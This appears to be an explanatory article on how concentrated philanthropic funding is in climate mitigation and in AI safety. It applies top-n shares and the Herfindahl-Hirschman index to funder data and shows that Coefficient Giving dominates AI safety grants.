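# Donor concentration in climate philanthropy and AI safety philanthropy

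## What is donor concentration, and how is it measured?

Donor concentration is the degree to which a field's philanthropic money comes from a few donors. It is higher when one family supplies most of the grants than when two hundred foundations each supply a small part. Economists have long measured how much of an industry's sales belong to its largest firms, and their formulas work equally well for gifts.

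Climate philanthropy is much less concentrated than AI safety philanthropy. Many large foundations and a great many private donors fund work on climate change. AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, has for most of its history depended on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook) and Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype) and a few others have supplied much of the rest of the funding.

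### What the money pays for

Climate mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing carbon from the air. Philanthropic grants for mitigation fund campaigns to reform electric utilities, lawsuits, diplomacy around United Nations negotiations, forest protection and research on lower-emission farming. Clean electricity was the largest sector in 2024, at $840 million (Menon and Dooley, 2026, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*). Public engagement, which covers grassroots organising and communications, also takes a large share. One typical grantee, the International Land and Forest Tenure Facility, helps Indigenous peoples and local communities secure legal rights to their land. By 2022 its partners had strengthened those rights over more than 18 million hectares, about twice the area of Portugal.

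AI safety grants mostly pay for research, policy work and training. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists examples from ten years of grantmaking. Evaluators use Cybench, a set of tests, to check whether new AI models could assist cyberattacks. Epoch AI publishes data on the computing power and abilities of leading models. Redwood Research develops safety measures meant to hold even if a model actively works against them, and the think tank RAND studies how to protect models from theft. A good deal of money also goes into finding people. The MATS programme pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact has taught more than 4,500 people in online courses.

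### The two totals

The standard count of climate giving comes from ClimateWorks Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that also makes grants. Its *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, about 2.1 per cent of philanthropic giving worldwide. ClimateWorks' chief executive, Helen Mountford, said in an interview published by the Packard Foundation that foundations gave about $6 billion of this.

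That leaves between $5.7 billion and $12.4 billion from individuals, a much less certain estimate. For foundations, ClimateWorks staff collect data from more than 90 large climate funders and add tax filings and other public records. For individuals, they start from market research by two outside firms and put wide margins around it, a method that *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) described for the previous year's figures. The foundation figures also change slightly between editions. Menon and Dooley report a 30 per cent rise from 2023 to 2024, but the rise would be 25 per cent using the $4.8 billion that Esmaeili and colleagues first published for 2023.

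The figures for AI safety are rougher. In an October 2025 post, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy was roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. The post doesn't state the AI safety total, but dividing the climate figures by 20 gives a range of about $450 million to $750 million.

The ratio is best treated as only an order of magnitude. Its climate total includes the uncertain billions from individuals; counting only the foundations' $4.8 billion, with the same AI safety total, lowers the ratio to between 6 and 11. The AI safety total may also be too high. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a grantmaking platform's running digest of the field, lists funders whose 2025 figures add up to about $570 million, with some money counted twice. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety,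 security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Subtracting that growth alone from the $570 million would give a 2024 total of about $385 million and raise the ratio to between 23 and 39, unless Coefficient Giving counted funders that Manifund's table omits.

The ratio is also out of date. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to this work in 2026, and the amounts Manifund expects from all listed funders total about $1.85 billion. Dividing the 2024 climate total by that sum would give a ratio between 6 and 10. Some of the money is only planned and some is again counted twice, so the true ratio is probably higher, though still well below 20.

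Both totals cover only part of the money spent on each problem. ClimateWorks counts adaptation, the work of coping with a warmer climate, separately. ClimateWorks Foundation (2025) drew on data from 40 foundations to do so, and Holder's *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m* reported that sum as a record for a single year. Government and business spending is far larger. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (2026) puts climate finance of all kinds above $2 trillion, more than a hundred times the top of the philanthropic range. A philanthropic total for AI safety also leaves out the safety teams that AI companies employ and the research that governments fund. It can miss philanthropic grants too. Manifund could not find Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called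 Resolution, in the adviser's public database.

### The formulas

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-n share, the part of a field's funding that comes from its n largest donors. Write each donor's share as a fraction of the total, with the largest first:

top-n share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

The top-n share is easy to grasp, but it depends on the choice of n and doesn't show how the money is split among the n donors. The top-2 share is 90 per cent whether the two largest donors give 45 per cent each or one gives 89 per cent and the other 1 per cent.

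The concentration index avoids both problems by squaring every donor's share and adding up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + … (over all donors)

Squaring each donor's share gives large donors more weight. The sum of the squares is the chance that two dollars drawn at random from the field came from the same donor. It is 1 with a single donor and 1/N with N equal donors. Economists call this measure the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and competition authorities use it to judge mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* uses percentages, so four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent of a market score 2,600 out of a possible 10,000. On the 0 to 1 scale, the same market scores 0.26.

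One divided by the index gives the effective number of donors, which is the number of donors giving equal amounts that would produce the same index. Political scientists use the same calculation to find the effective number of parties in a parliament.

If a field has three donors who give 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the money, the top-1 share is 60 per cent and the top-2 share is 90 per cent. The index is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and the effective number of donors is 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2. If ten donors giving 1 per cent each replaced the smallest donor, the field would have twelve donors, but the index would fall only to 0.451 and the effective number would still be about 2.2. The number of small donors has little effect on the index when their combined share stays the same.

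Small donors affect measured concentration a great deal when they enlarge the total. Suppose large donors supply a fraction f of all the money and have an index H among themselves, and the remaining donors are so small that their squared shares are negligible. Each large donor's share of the whole is then f times its share among the large donors, so the index for the whole field is f²H. According to ClimateWorks' estimates, foundations supply between a third and a half of climate mitigation giving. Including individuals would therefore give roughly four to nine times as many effective donors as counting only foundations. This slightly overstates the increase, because some individuals give on the scale of foundations. The research firms put large individual gifts at between $215 million and $1.9 billion in 2023. Still, any comparison of the two fields has to use the same kind of total for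 both.

### Who counts as one donor

To use the formulas, we need a list of donors, and to make that list we have to decide whose money it is. A donor, in the strict sense, is the person or family whose wealth is given away. An adviser chooses or recommends grants with that money. The source of the wealth is distinct from both, such as the company whose shares make up a donor's fortune.

Coefficient Giving is an adviser, though writers often treat it as identical to Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all its causes, of which over $200 million came from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Crediting the full amount to Moskovitz and Tuna would misattribute about a fifth of it. Counting each adviser as a separate donor would also be wrong, because it would count Moskovitz as three donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began as the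 vehicle for Tallinn's giving, took on Moskovitz as a second funder in 2026. He is paying for $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the fund's main round, according to Manifund. He also put money into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer grantmaking platform.

Intermediaries, which receive grants and use the money to make grants of their own, create a further risk of double counting. For example, the backers of the intermediary ClimateWorks include the Bezos Earth Fund and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (Beasley, 2023, *Climate philanthropy report shows 'disappointing' lack of funding*). If both a foundation and ClimateWorks appear in the list as donors, the same dollar can be counted twice.

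The three-donor example shows how much the choice of unit can change measured concentration. Suppose donors A, B and C give 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the funding, A and C follow the same adviser, and B and C both hold their fortunes in shares of one company.

| Unit | Shares | Concentration index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 60, 30, 10 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Adviser | 70, 30 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
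| Source of wealth | 60, 40 | 0.52 | 1.9 |

Which row to use depends on the question. The first row suits questions about withdrawal, because a donor can lose interest. Counting advisers is better for estimating how many separate judgements lie behind the grants. The source of wealth matters most in a market crash, when otherwise unconnected donors whose wealth comes from the same source may have to cut back together. This is becoming more relevant to AI safety because the OpenAI Foundation, a new funder, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy.

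### Pledges, awards and payments

A pledge is a donor's announcement of a gift, which may come years before anyone spends the money. An award follows when the funder commits a definite sum to a particular group, and the payments may then run over several years. ClimateWorks staff count yearly payments where they know them and leave a pledge out until payments begin. Esmaeili and colleagues give the example of a $50 million gift spread over ten years, which counts as $5 million a year. When ClimateWorks staff do not know how long a grant runs, they count the whole sum in its first year.

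Coefficient Giving's headline figures, by contrast, are commitments. They include more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Under ClimateWorks' method, those two grants would count as about $58 million a year instead of $138 million at once. Part of the jump in AI safety giving in 2026 is therefore money that grantees will receive later. Counting commitments also distorts concentration, because a large multi-year award raises a donor's share in the year of the award and lowers it afterwards. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025.

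The gap can be even wider for a funder that is just starting. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reporting that Manifund cites. Announced awards can also fall through. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one recommendation three days after publishing it because of the recipient's public statements.

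### Neglectedness and the questions that concentration raises

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. Funders take it as a sign of how much good an extra dollar can do, because early donors can pick the best opportunities, leaving weaker ones for later donors. Coefficient Giving uses the ratio of 20 as evidence that AI safety needs more money.

Two fields with the same total funding may behave very differently if one of them has a single main donor. The most obvious difference is stability, since a change in that donor's wealth or priorities could remove much of the field's income. Another is the range of strategies that get tried. Coefficient Giving concedes that other funders could correct its "blind spots", and says it was slow to recognise how much advances in AI had raised the value of technical safety research. Concentration may also affect recipients'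 independence, and many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source.

Concentration may change how neglected a cause really is. If the main donor would fund any good project, a new donor may only replace money the project would have received anyway. But if the main donor rules out whole kinds of work, as Good Ventures does with some conservative policy groups, those groups may be short of money however much money the field receives in total.

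## How concentrated is climate giving?

No known donor supplies as much as a tenth of the philanthropic money for climate mitigation in a typical year. Among foundations alone, the largest donor's share has been higher, at about a sixth in 2021. Both figures are approximate. ClimateWorks staff combine what foundations tell them into totals for the field, so outsiders can't calculate the concentration index (the sum of the donors' squared shares) directly. They can work out limits for it from the combined shares of the largest donors and the donors' own figures.

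### The main donors

*Green Heavyweights*, from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, ranks the 25 largest US environmental grantmakers. Its figures are for 2021, and most come from the funders themselves. Environmental giving covers more than climate mitigation. The Packard Foundation's total, for example, includes money for the Monterey Bay Aquarium, and Coefficient Giving came twentieth because of its grants for farm animal welfare.

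Later figures are available for some of these donors. The Los Angeles Times article *Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* gives 2025 amounts for Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and his former wife, MacKenzie Scott. The technology news site GeekWire reported the first climate grants from Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft. The amount below for the Sequoia Climate Foundation, a California funder only a few years old, comes from Granted AI, an automated summary of tax filings, and is less certain.

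| Donor | Amount | Year | What the amount covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie Scott | over $1 billion | 2025 | environmental groups | Los Angeles Times |
| Gates Foundation | $398 million | 2021 | agricultural development | Inside Philanthropy |
| Hewlett Foundation | $293 million | 2021 | environment | Inside Philanthropy |
| Bloomberg Philanthropies | $275 million | 2021 | environment | Inside Philanthropy |
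| Sequoia Climate Foundation | $257 million | 2023 | all grants | Granted AI |
| Ballmer Group | $217 million | 2022 | first climate grants | GeekWire |
| Bezos Earth Fund | $183 million | 2025 | climate and nature | Los Angeles Times |
| Packard Foundation | $177 million | 2021 | environment | Inside Philanthropy |

The table's rows cover different years and categories, so they don't form a ranking. Bloomberg's row probably understates his current giving. *Experts highlight climate philanthropy as 'strategic'* (Giannotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times analysis that puts his climate commitments at more than $3 billion over ten years, or about $300 million a year. *An Influx of Climate Cash* (2026), from the journalists' society SEJ, summarizes a New York Times report that he announced another $590 million for environmental work in June 2026. Of that, $285 million was for the shift from fossil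 fuels to renewable energy, and the rest was for ocean conservation and cleaner air.

Scott's row has the opposite problem, since the groups she supports do many things besides cutting emissions. Her largest climate gift in 2025 was $90 million to Forests, People, Climate, which fights tropical deforestation, and she gave $60 million to the Global Methane Hub, according to the Hindustan Times' *MacKenzie Scott, Jeff Bezos’ former wife, gave $60 million to fight methane*. The two gifts make up at most 15 per cent of her environmental total. The Hub gives out about $100 million a year but has no row of its own because it is an intermediary.

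The Earth Fund gives to nature as well as climate. In 2026 it put $100 million into a project to save 100 endangered species, according to the Observer's *How Jeff Bezos’ $10B Earth Fund Has Fought Climate Change* (2026). *Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030* (Lake, 2026) reports more than $100 million for the Amazon rainforest and $34 million for new clothing materials. The ClimateWorks definitions count preventing deforestation as mitigation, so much of the Amazon money would qualify, but money for saving endangered species would not.

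Bill Gates is the hardest donor to rank. All of his $398 million in the table went to farming programmes, which mostly help people cope with a changing climate. On grants for mitigation alone, he would rank well below second place. His climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy, makes some grants, but it also invests in companies and lobbies for policies. Inside Philanthropy reported that he had raised more than $1.5 billion for it. Investors hope to make a profit, so adding that money to other donors' grants would greatly overstate his share of climate giving.

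A worldwide list would also include the large European foundations, which Inside Philanthropy left out. Among them are the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and the Quadrature Climate Foundation, both in London, and the IKEA Foundation, which in 2024 put $100 million into electric transport in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Two American donors have become more important since 2021. According to the Los Angeles Times, the family foundation of Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Ballmer's Rainier Climate have "quietly increased" their climate giving. Both declined to comment.

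### What the top-ten share implies

*Giving for Climate Change & Clean Energy* (Kavate and Harris, 2021) provides the best-known measurement of concentration. It uses grant records from Candid, a non-profit that collects data on foundations, to examine US climate and clean energy grants from 2014 to 2018. The ten largest institutional funders gave $1.3 billion, half of the total. Five of them gave nearly 70 per cent of that $1.3 billion: the Hewlett, Packard, Sea Change and MacArthur foundations and the Energy Foundation, an intermediary.

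These two percentages are enough to set limits on the index. They divide the field into three groups:

- Five largest funders: 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 of the money
- Next five: 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15
- Everyone else: 0.50

The index is lowest when the money within each group is spread as evenly as possible. The five largest funders then have 7 per cent each and the next five have 3 per cent each. If the remaining half comes from a great many small funders, its squares add almost nothing:

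H = 5 × 0.07² + 5 × 0.03² = 0.029

One divided by 0.029 gives about 34 effective donors.

The index is highest when one funder is as large as the percentages allow. The next five funders average 3 per cent, so none of the top five can have less than 3 per cent. If four of them have exactly that, the leader has 35 − 12 = 23 per cent. The remaining half of the money adds most to the index when it comes in the largest possible pieces, and no piece can be larger than the tenth funder's 3 per cent. For equal pieces, the sum of the squares is the total share multiplied by the size of one piece, here 0.50 × 0.03. So:

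H = 0.23² + 9 × 0.03² + 0.50 × 0.03 = 0.076

US climate grantmaking in those years had a concentration index of roughly 0.03 to 0.08, equivalent to about 13 to 34 donors giving equal amounts.

The Energy Foundation received more climate money than any other US group and passed much of it on as grants, so Candid counts some dollars twice. Correcting this would make little difference in the even case, because removing the Energy Foundation's 7 per cent from both the list and the total would leave the index at 0.028.

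A bigger limitation is that the data end in 2018, before Bezos, Scott and several other billionaires began funding climate work. They also cover only institutions funding work inside the United States. Inside Philanthropy's 2021 list allows a more recent calculation, though it covers environmental giving as a whole. Excluding two intermediaries, ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation, leaves 23 donors who together gave about $3.7 billion. The Earth Fund supplied 16 per cent of this and the top five donors 53 per cent. Summing the squares of all 23 shares gives an index of 0.076, or about 13 effective donors.

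It is a coincidence that the effective number is again 13. The 2021 figure treats 23 donors as the whole field, and including the other funders would lower the index. For example, if the 23 supplied two-thirds of all environmental giving, the index for the whole field would be 0.034 and the effective number about 30.

Bezos and Scott, whose fortunes both come from Amazon shares, together account for more than a quarter of the money on the list. Counting them as a single source of wealth raises the concentration index from 0.076 to 0.11 and lowers the effective number of donors from 13 to 9.

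### Changes at the top

Before 2020, the leading climate funders were mostly foundations endowed from older fortunes. In 2020, Bezos awarded $791 million in a single round of grants. Kavate and Harris found that this equaled half of all foundation grants for climate in the previous year.

The share would be about a third of the total for 2020 itself, which Esmaeili and colleagues later calculated as $2.3 billion, but this would compare awards with payments. The World Resources Institute, one of five organisations that received $100 million each, was to spread its grant over five years.

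The 2021 figures are more comparable. *The wealthy donated up to $12.5 billion to climate change organizations* (Rendon, 2022) reported that the Bezos Earth Fund gave $519.2 million of the $3.1 billion that came from foundations, or 17 per cent. ClimateWorks staff later revised the foundation total for 2021 up to $3.4 billion, which lowers the share to 15 per cent. Including gifts from individuals, the field received between $7.5 billion and $12.5 billion, of which the Earth Fund gave 4 to 7 per cent.

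By 2025 the Earth Fund's giving had fallen sharply to $183 million, equal to about 3 per cent of the $6 billion that foundations gave in 2024. The 2025 total isn't known yet, but Menon and Dooley report early signs that giving held steady or grew, so the fund's true share was probably no higher. Fund officials expected to give at least $400 million in 2026, equal to nearly 7 per cent of the 2024 total. These recent shares are upper estimates for mitigation, because the fund's spending includes its work on nature.

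Bezos's share fell from 17 to 3 per cent, but the largest donor's share of the field fell by less. Bloomberg's average of $300 million a year would be 5 per cent of foundation giving in 2024. Scott may have given more than either Bezos or Bloomberg in 2025. ClimateWorks staff have treated her as an individual donor, so her giving should be compared with the total for the whole field rather than foundation giving alone. Even if all of her environmental giving counted as mitigation, $1 billion would be between 5 and 9 per cent of the 2024 total.

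The largest climate funder has probably changed at least twice in a decade, from an old foundation to Bezos and then to Scott or Bloomberg. The rankings below first place changed even more. The MacArthur and Sea Change foundations were among the five largest US climate funders from 2014 to 2018, but in the 2021 environmental ranking MacArthur came twenty-first and Sea Change twenty-third.

They had not necessarily cut back. The five leaders of the earlier period gave an average of about $36 million a year each to US climate work, and in 2021 Sea Change gave $44 million and MacArthur $51 million. The two lists cover different categories of grant, but they seem to have dropped in rank mainly because much richer donors overtook them. Kavate and Harris counted a total of about $520 million a year in grants to US climate work, almost exactly what the Earth Fund alone gave worldwide in 2021.

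Hewlett and Packard held their positions better, ranking fourth and seventh. Funders that hadn't existed a few years before were also on the list, with the Earth Fund first, Scott's Yield Giving third and Sequoia eleventh. Billionaires financed roughly two-thirds of the grantmakers listed.

### From three foundations to many donors

Large-scale climate philanthropy began with a very small group of funders. In 2008 the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations committed $1 billion over five years. Much of the money went through the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks, which Hewlett and Packard helped found. According to Kavate and Harris, these three and a handful of other private foundations dominated the field for years afterwards.

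Foundation giving then grew from nearly $900 million in 2015 (Desanlis, Matsumae and colleagues, *Funding trends 2021*, 2021) to $6 billion in 2024. The $200 million a year that the three founders once promised would be 3 per cent of the 2024 total.

The number of serious funders grew as well. In 2018, 29 philanthropies together pledged $4 billion for climate work over five years. By the end of 2020, the group had grown to 39 and had raised its pledge to $6 billion by 2025. Robb Report's *How Philanthropists Finally Went All in on Fighting Climate Change* lists several new climate donors from about this time. Laurene Powell Jobs, the widow of Steve Jobs, pledged $3.5 billion. Yvon Chouinard's family gave away the clothing company Patagonia and directed its future profits, an estimated $100 million a year, to climate causes. The technology entrepreneur Chris Larsen contributed $120 million.

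New donors don't always make a field less concentrated. Kavate and Harris write that the climate field had become less top-heavy, yet they also say that the new billionaires "reinforce the dynamic of top-heavy dominance". Both can be true, because the effect depends on how large a newcomer is. Suppose a field has an index H and a new donor arrives who supplies a share x of the enlarged total. Every existing donor's share shrinks by the factor 1 − x, so the new index is:

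H′ = (1 − x)²H + x²

This is lower than H only if x is less than 2H ÷ (1 + H). The newcomer's share must therefore be below 5.6 per cent if the index is 0.029, or below 14 per cent if it is 0.076.

The formula suggests that Bezos's Earth Fund at first made foundation giving more concentrated. Its share in 2021 was 15 to 17 per cent, above both limits. If the other foundations had the same index as the US field had in 2014 to 2018, a share of 17 per cent would have raised the index from 0.029 to 0.048, or from 0.076 to 0.081. At a share of 3 per cent, the fund slightly lowers the index. The assumption about the other foundations is rough because it extends a US measurement to the whole world, but the direction of the change doesn't depend much on the exact figure.

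Smaller new donors have more clearly made climate giving less concentrated. Sequoia gave $257 million in 2023, about 5 per cent of that year's foundation total and just under the stricter limit. Powell Jobs's Waverley Street Foundation must spend its endowment by 2035. Inside Philanthropy calculated that this would take about $235 million a year, or 4 per cent of foundation giving in 2024.

The totals also suggest that climate giving has become less concentrated. Foundations other than the Earth Fund gave about $2.9 billion in 2021. Even if the Earth Fund had given as much in 2024 as it did in 2021, the others would have given about $5.5 billion, nearly twice their 2021 total. The growth since 2021 therefore came mainly from donors other than Bezos. Part of it may have come from a few very large funders, so the totals don't prove that the index fell by half.

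The evidence suggests that concentration among foundations was high after 2008, when a few foundations led climate giving, and declined as others joined. It probably rose for a year or two when Bezos began giving, but has since fallen again, and there are now more large donors than ever before.

### Gifts from individuals

This evidence covers only foundations and a few prominent billionaires. Individuals provide about half to two-thirds of climate giving, and the ClimateWorks estimates don't break that money down by donor. The concentration index for the whole field depends on whether those billions come from thousands of people or a few dozen.

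If individual gifts are all small, the index for the whole field is f²H, where f is the foundations' share of the total, 33 to 51 per cent in 2024. Using the older range of 0.029 to 0.076 for H again gives an index between 0.003, equivalent to more than 300 equal donors, and 0.02, equivalent to 50.

Some individual gifts are very large, however. The investor John Doerr and his wife, Ann, gave Stanford University $1.1 billion for a school of climate and sustainability. Esmaeili and colleagues explain that the main market estimate of individual giving leaves out such gifts, so they add them separately. Even if large gifts totaled $1.9 billion in 2023, the upper estimate, smaller donors would still have given at least $3 billion.

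The large gifts would raise concentration most if one person had given the whole $1.9 billion in 2023 and the field's total was at the bottom of its range, $9.3 billion. That person's share would be 20 per cent, which would add 0.042 to the index. Foundations, at the top of their range, would add another 0.020, bringing the index to 0.062 and the effective number of donors to about 16. The real number is almost certainly higher, because large gifts come from several people and the total was probably above the minimum.

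Foundations' share of climate giving has also grown, from between 22 and 37 per cent in 2020 to between 33 and 51 per cent in 2024. The 2020 range uses the revised foundation figure of $2.3 billion and Desanlis and colleagues' estimate that individuals gave between $4 billion and $8 billion that year. Because the formula squares this share, the increase alone would roughly double the index for the whole field. Climate giving as a whole may therefore have become more concentrated even as the foundations within it became more varied.

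That possibility depends on estimates with wide margins of error. Individual and foundation giving can also move in opposite directions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023) reports that donations from individuals fell in 2022 while grants from foundations rose by 12 per cent.

Counting donors by foundation can make one donor look like two. Tax filings suggest that Sequoia's money comes from C. Frederick Taylor, a hedge fund investor who also finances another large grantmaker, the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund.

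## How concentrated is AI safety giving?

In 2025 Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave about 70 per cent of recorded philanthropic funding for AI safety. The effective number of donors, meaning the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration, was below two. If the main funders carry out their plans for 2026, the couple's share will fall to a little over half and the effective number of donors will rise to about three.

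These figures come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin. It gives an amount for each funder, so readers can calculate the concentration index directly, which isn't possible for climate philanthropy. Many of the amounts are best guesses from public information, so it matters how much a wrong guess would change the index.

### The funders and whose money they move

Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, draws mainly on the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook and later at the software company Asana. In late 2025 Forbes India put his personal wealth at $11 billion, with about $10 billion more already in Good Ventures. About a decade earlier, he and Tuna had given $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy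 boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026 and expects about half of that to go to AI.

Several other funders draw on a single fortune. Jaan Tallinn alone funded the $34.92 million round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, spends mostly on academic research. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026, committing €50 million over three to seven years. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

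Other organisations combine or direct the money of many donors. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises people who give at least $1 million a year and runs private funds for those giving over $100,000. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, makes quick grants for urgent needs. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

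The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Its managers raised money from the public and from larger funders, and in 2022 about 40 per cent came from Coefficient Giving. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, invites several donors to fund the same round of applications.

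Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, is harder to classify. Manifund's profile names four founders but no donor. Macroscopic funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between advanced AI systems, and also invests for profit.

### The index for 2025 and 2026

The table takes its amounts from Manifund's bulletin and adds each funder's share of the total. The 2025 columns show past grants, and the 2026 columns show what funders expect to give by the end of the year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, appears because it began making grants on a large scale in 2026.

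| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share, % | 2026 expected, $ million | Share, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2 | 1,000 | 54.0 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 | 13.5 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6 | 200 | 10.8 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3 | 100 | 5.4 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2 | 64 | 3.5 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 45 | 2.4 |
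| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6 | 40 | 2.2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8 | 20 | 1.1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.6 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 566 | 100 | 1,852 | 100 |

Squaring the shares for 2025 and adding them up gives:

H = 0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + … = 0.54

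The effective number of donors is therefore about 1.8. For 2026 the sum is:

H = 0.540² + 0.135² + 0.108² + 0.054² + 0.054² + 0.035² + … = 0.33

This gives about 3.0 effective donors.

Coefficient Giving's squared share makes up 96 per cent of the 2025 index and 88 per cent of the 2026 index, so how the smaller funders divide the rest has little effect on either index. Correcting the smaller funders' amounts changes the index mainly by changing the total, and therefore Coefficient Giving's share.

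The index falls because the other funders plan to increase their giving faster than Coefficient Giving does. The other funders together gave $157 million in 2025 and expect to give $852 million in 2026, more than five times as much. Coefficient Giving's total would grow about two and a half times.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, writes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. In the 2025 figures, the only exception is Longview, whose total is about a seventh of Coefficient Giving's. In 2026, the OpenAI Foundation would also be an exception, at a quarter, and Longview would rise to a fifth.

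### How far wrong could the figures be?

Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is the sum of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). Some of the second fund's money may have gone to risks other than AI. Using Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding would lower the index to 0.50. But that total may leave out policy work, and the public database omits some grants. If the true figure were $500 million, the index would be 0.59.

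The smaller rows also have problems. AISTOF publishes no yearly totals, and Manifund describes its estimates for such funders as best guesses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row includes other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share of its 2025 recommendations at about 86 per cent, and removing the rest would raise the index slightly, to 0.55. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, which granted $7 million in 2025. Adding that $7 million and a full $30 million for Astralis would lower the index to 0.48.

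A potentially larger omission is giving by individuals whom Coefficient Giving advises. In October 2025 it was advising over 20 donors on AI safety, typically helping them make their own grants instead of pooling their money. Those grants may not appear in any row. Another $100 million spread among many such donors would lower the 2025 index to 0.39.

For 2026, $1 billion is a reasonable estimate for Coefficient Giving and may be too low. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone, with more from dozens of other funders that Coefficient Giving advises. Coefficient Giving's forecast of over $1 billion excludes biosecurity. The public database shows only $287 million for 2026 so far across the same two funds, but it lacks several of the year's largest grants.

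The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so a narrow definition of AI safety would exclude some of it. Leaving the foundation out entirely would raise the index to 0.42.

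Longview's $200 million is a target from hiring materials that it has since taken down. The AI grant total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for 2026, but this assumes that the website was up to date in December and that grants continued at the same pace.

Astralis and Macroscopic may also miss their targets. Astralis had raised just over $60 million of its planned $100 million by August, and Macroscopic planned to give "up to" $100 million. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million, Astralis $60 million and Macroscopic the same $30 million as in 2025, the index will be 0.41, and its fall from 2025 will be more than a third smaller than expected.

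Double counting has a smaller effect. BlueDot received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, so some of the money it grants may already be counted in the top row. AISTOF makes some grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund is spending about $2 million through Lightcone Commons. Removing repeated money from the smaller rows would reduce the total and raise the index, but removing BlueDot's entire row would raise it by less than 0.01.

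The next table shows the main corrections one at a time. The extra money from small donors is hypothetical.

| Year | Correction | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | None | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving gave $351 million | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving gave $500 million | 0.59 | 1.7 |
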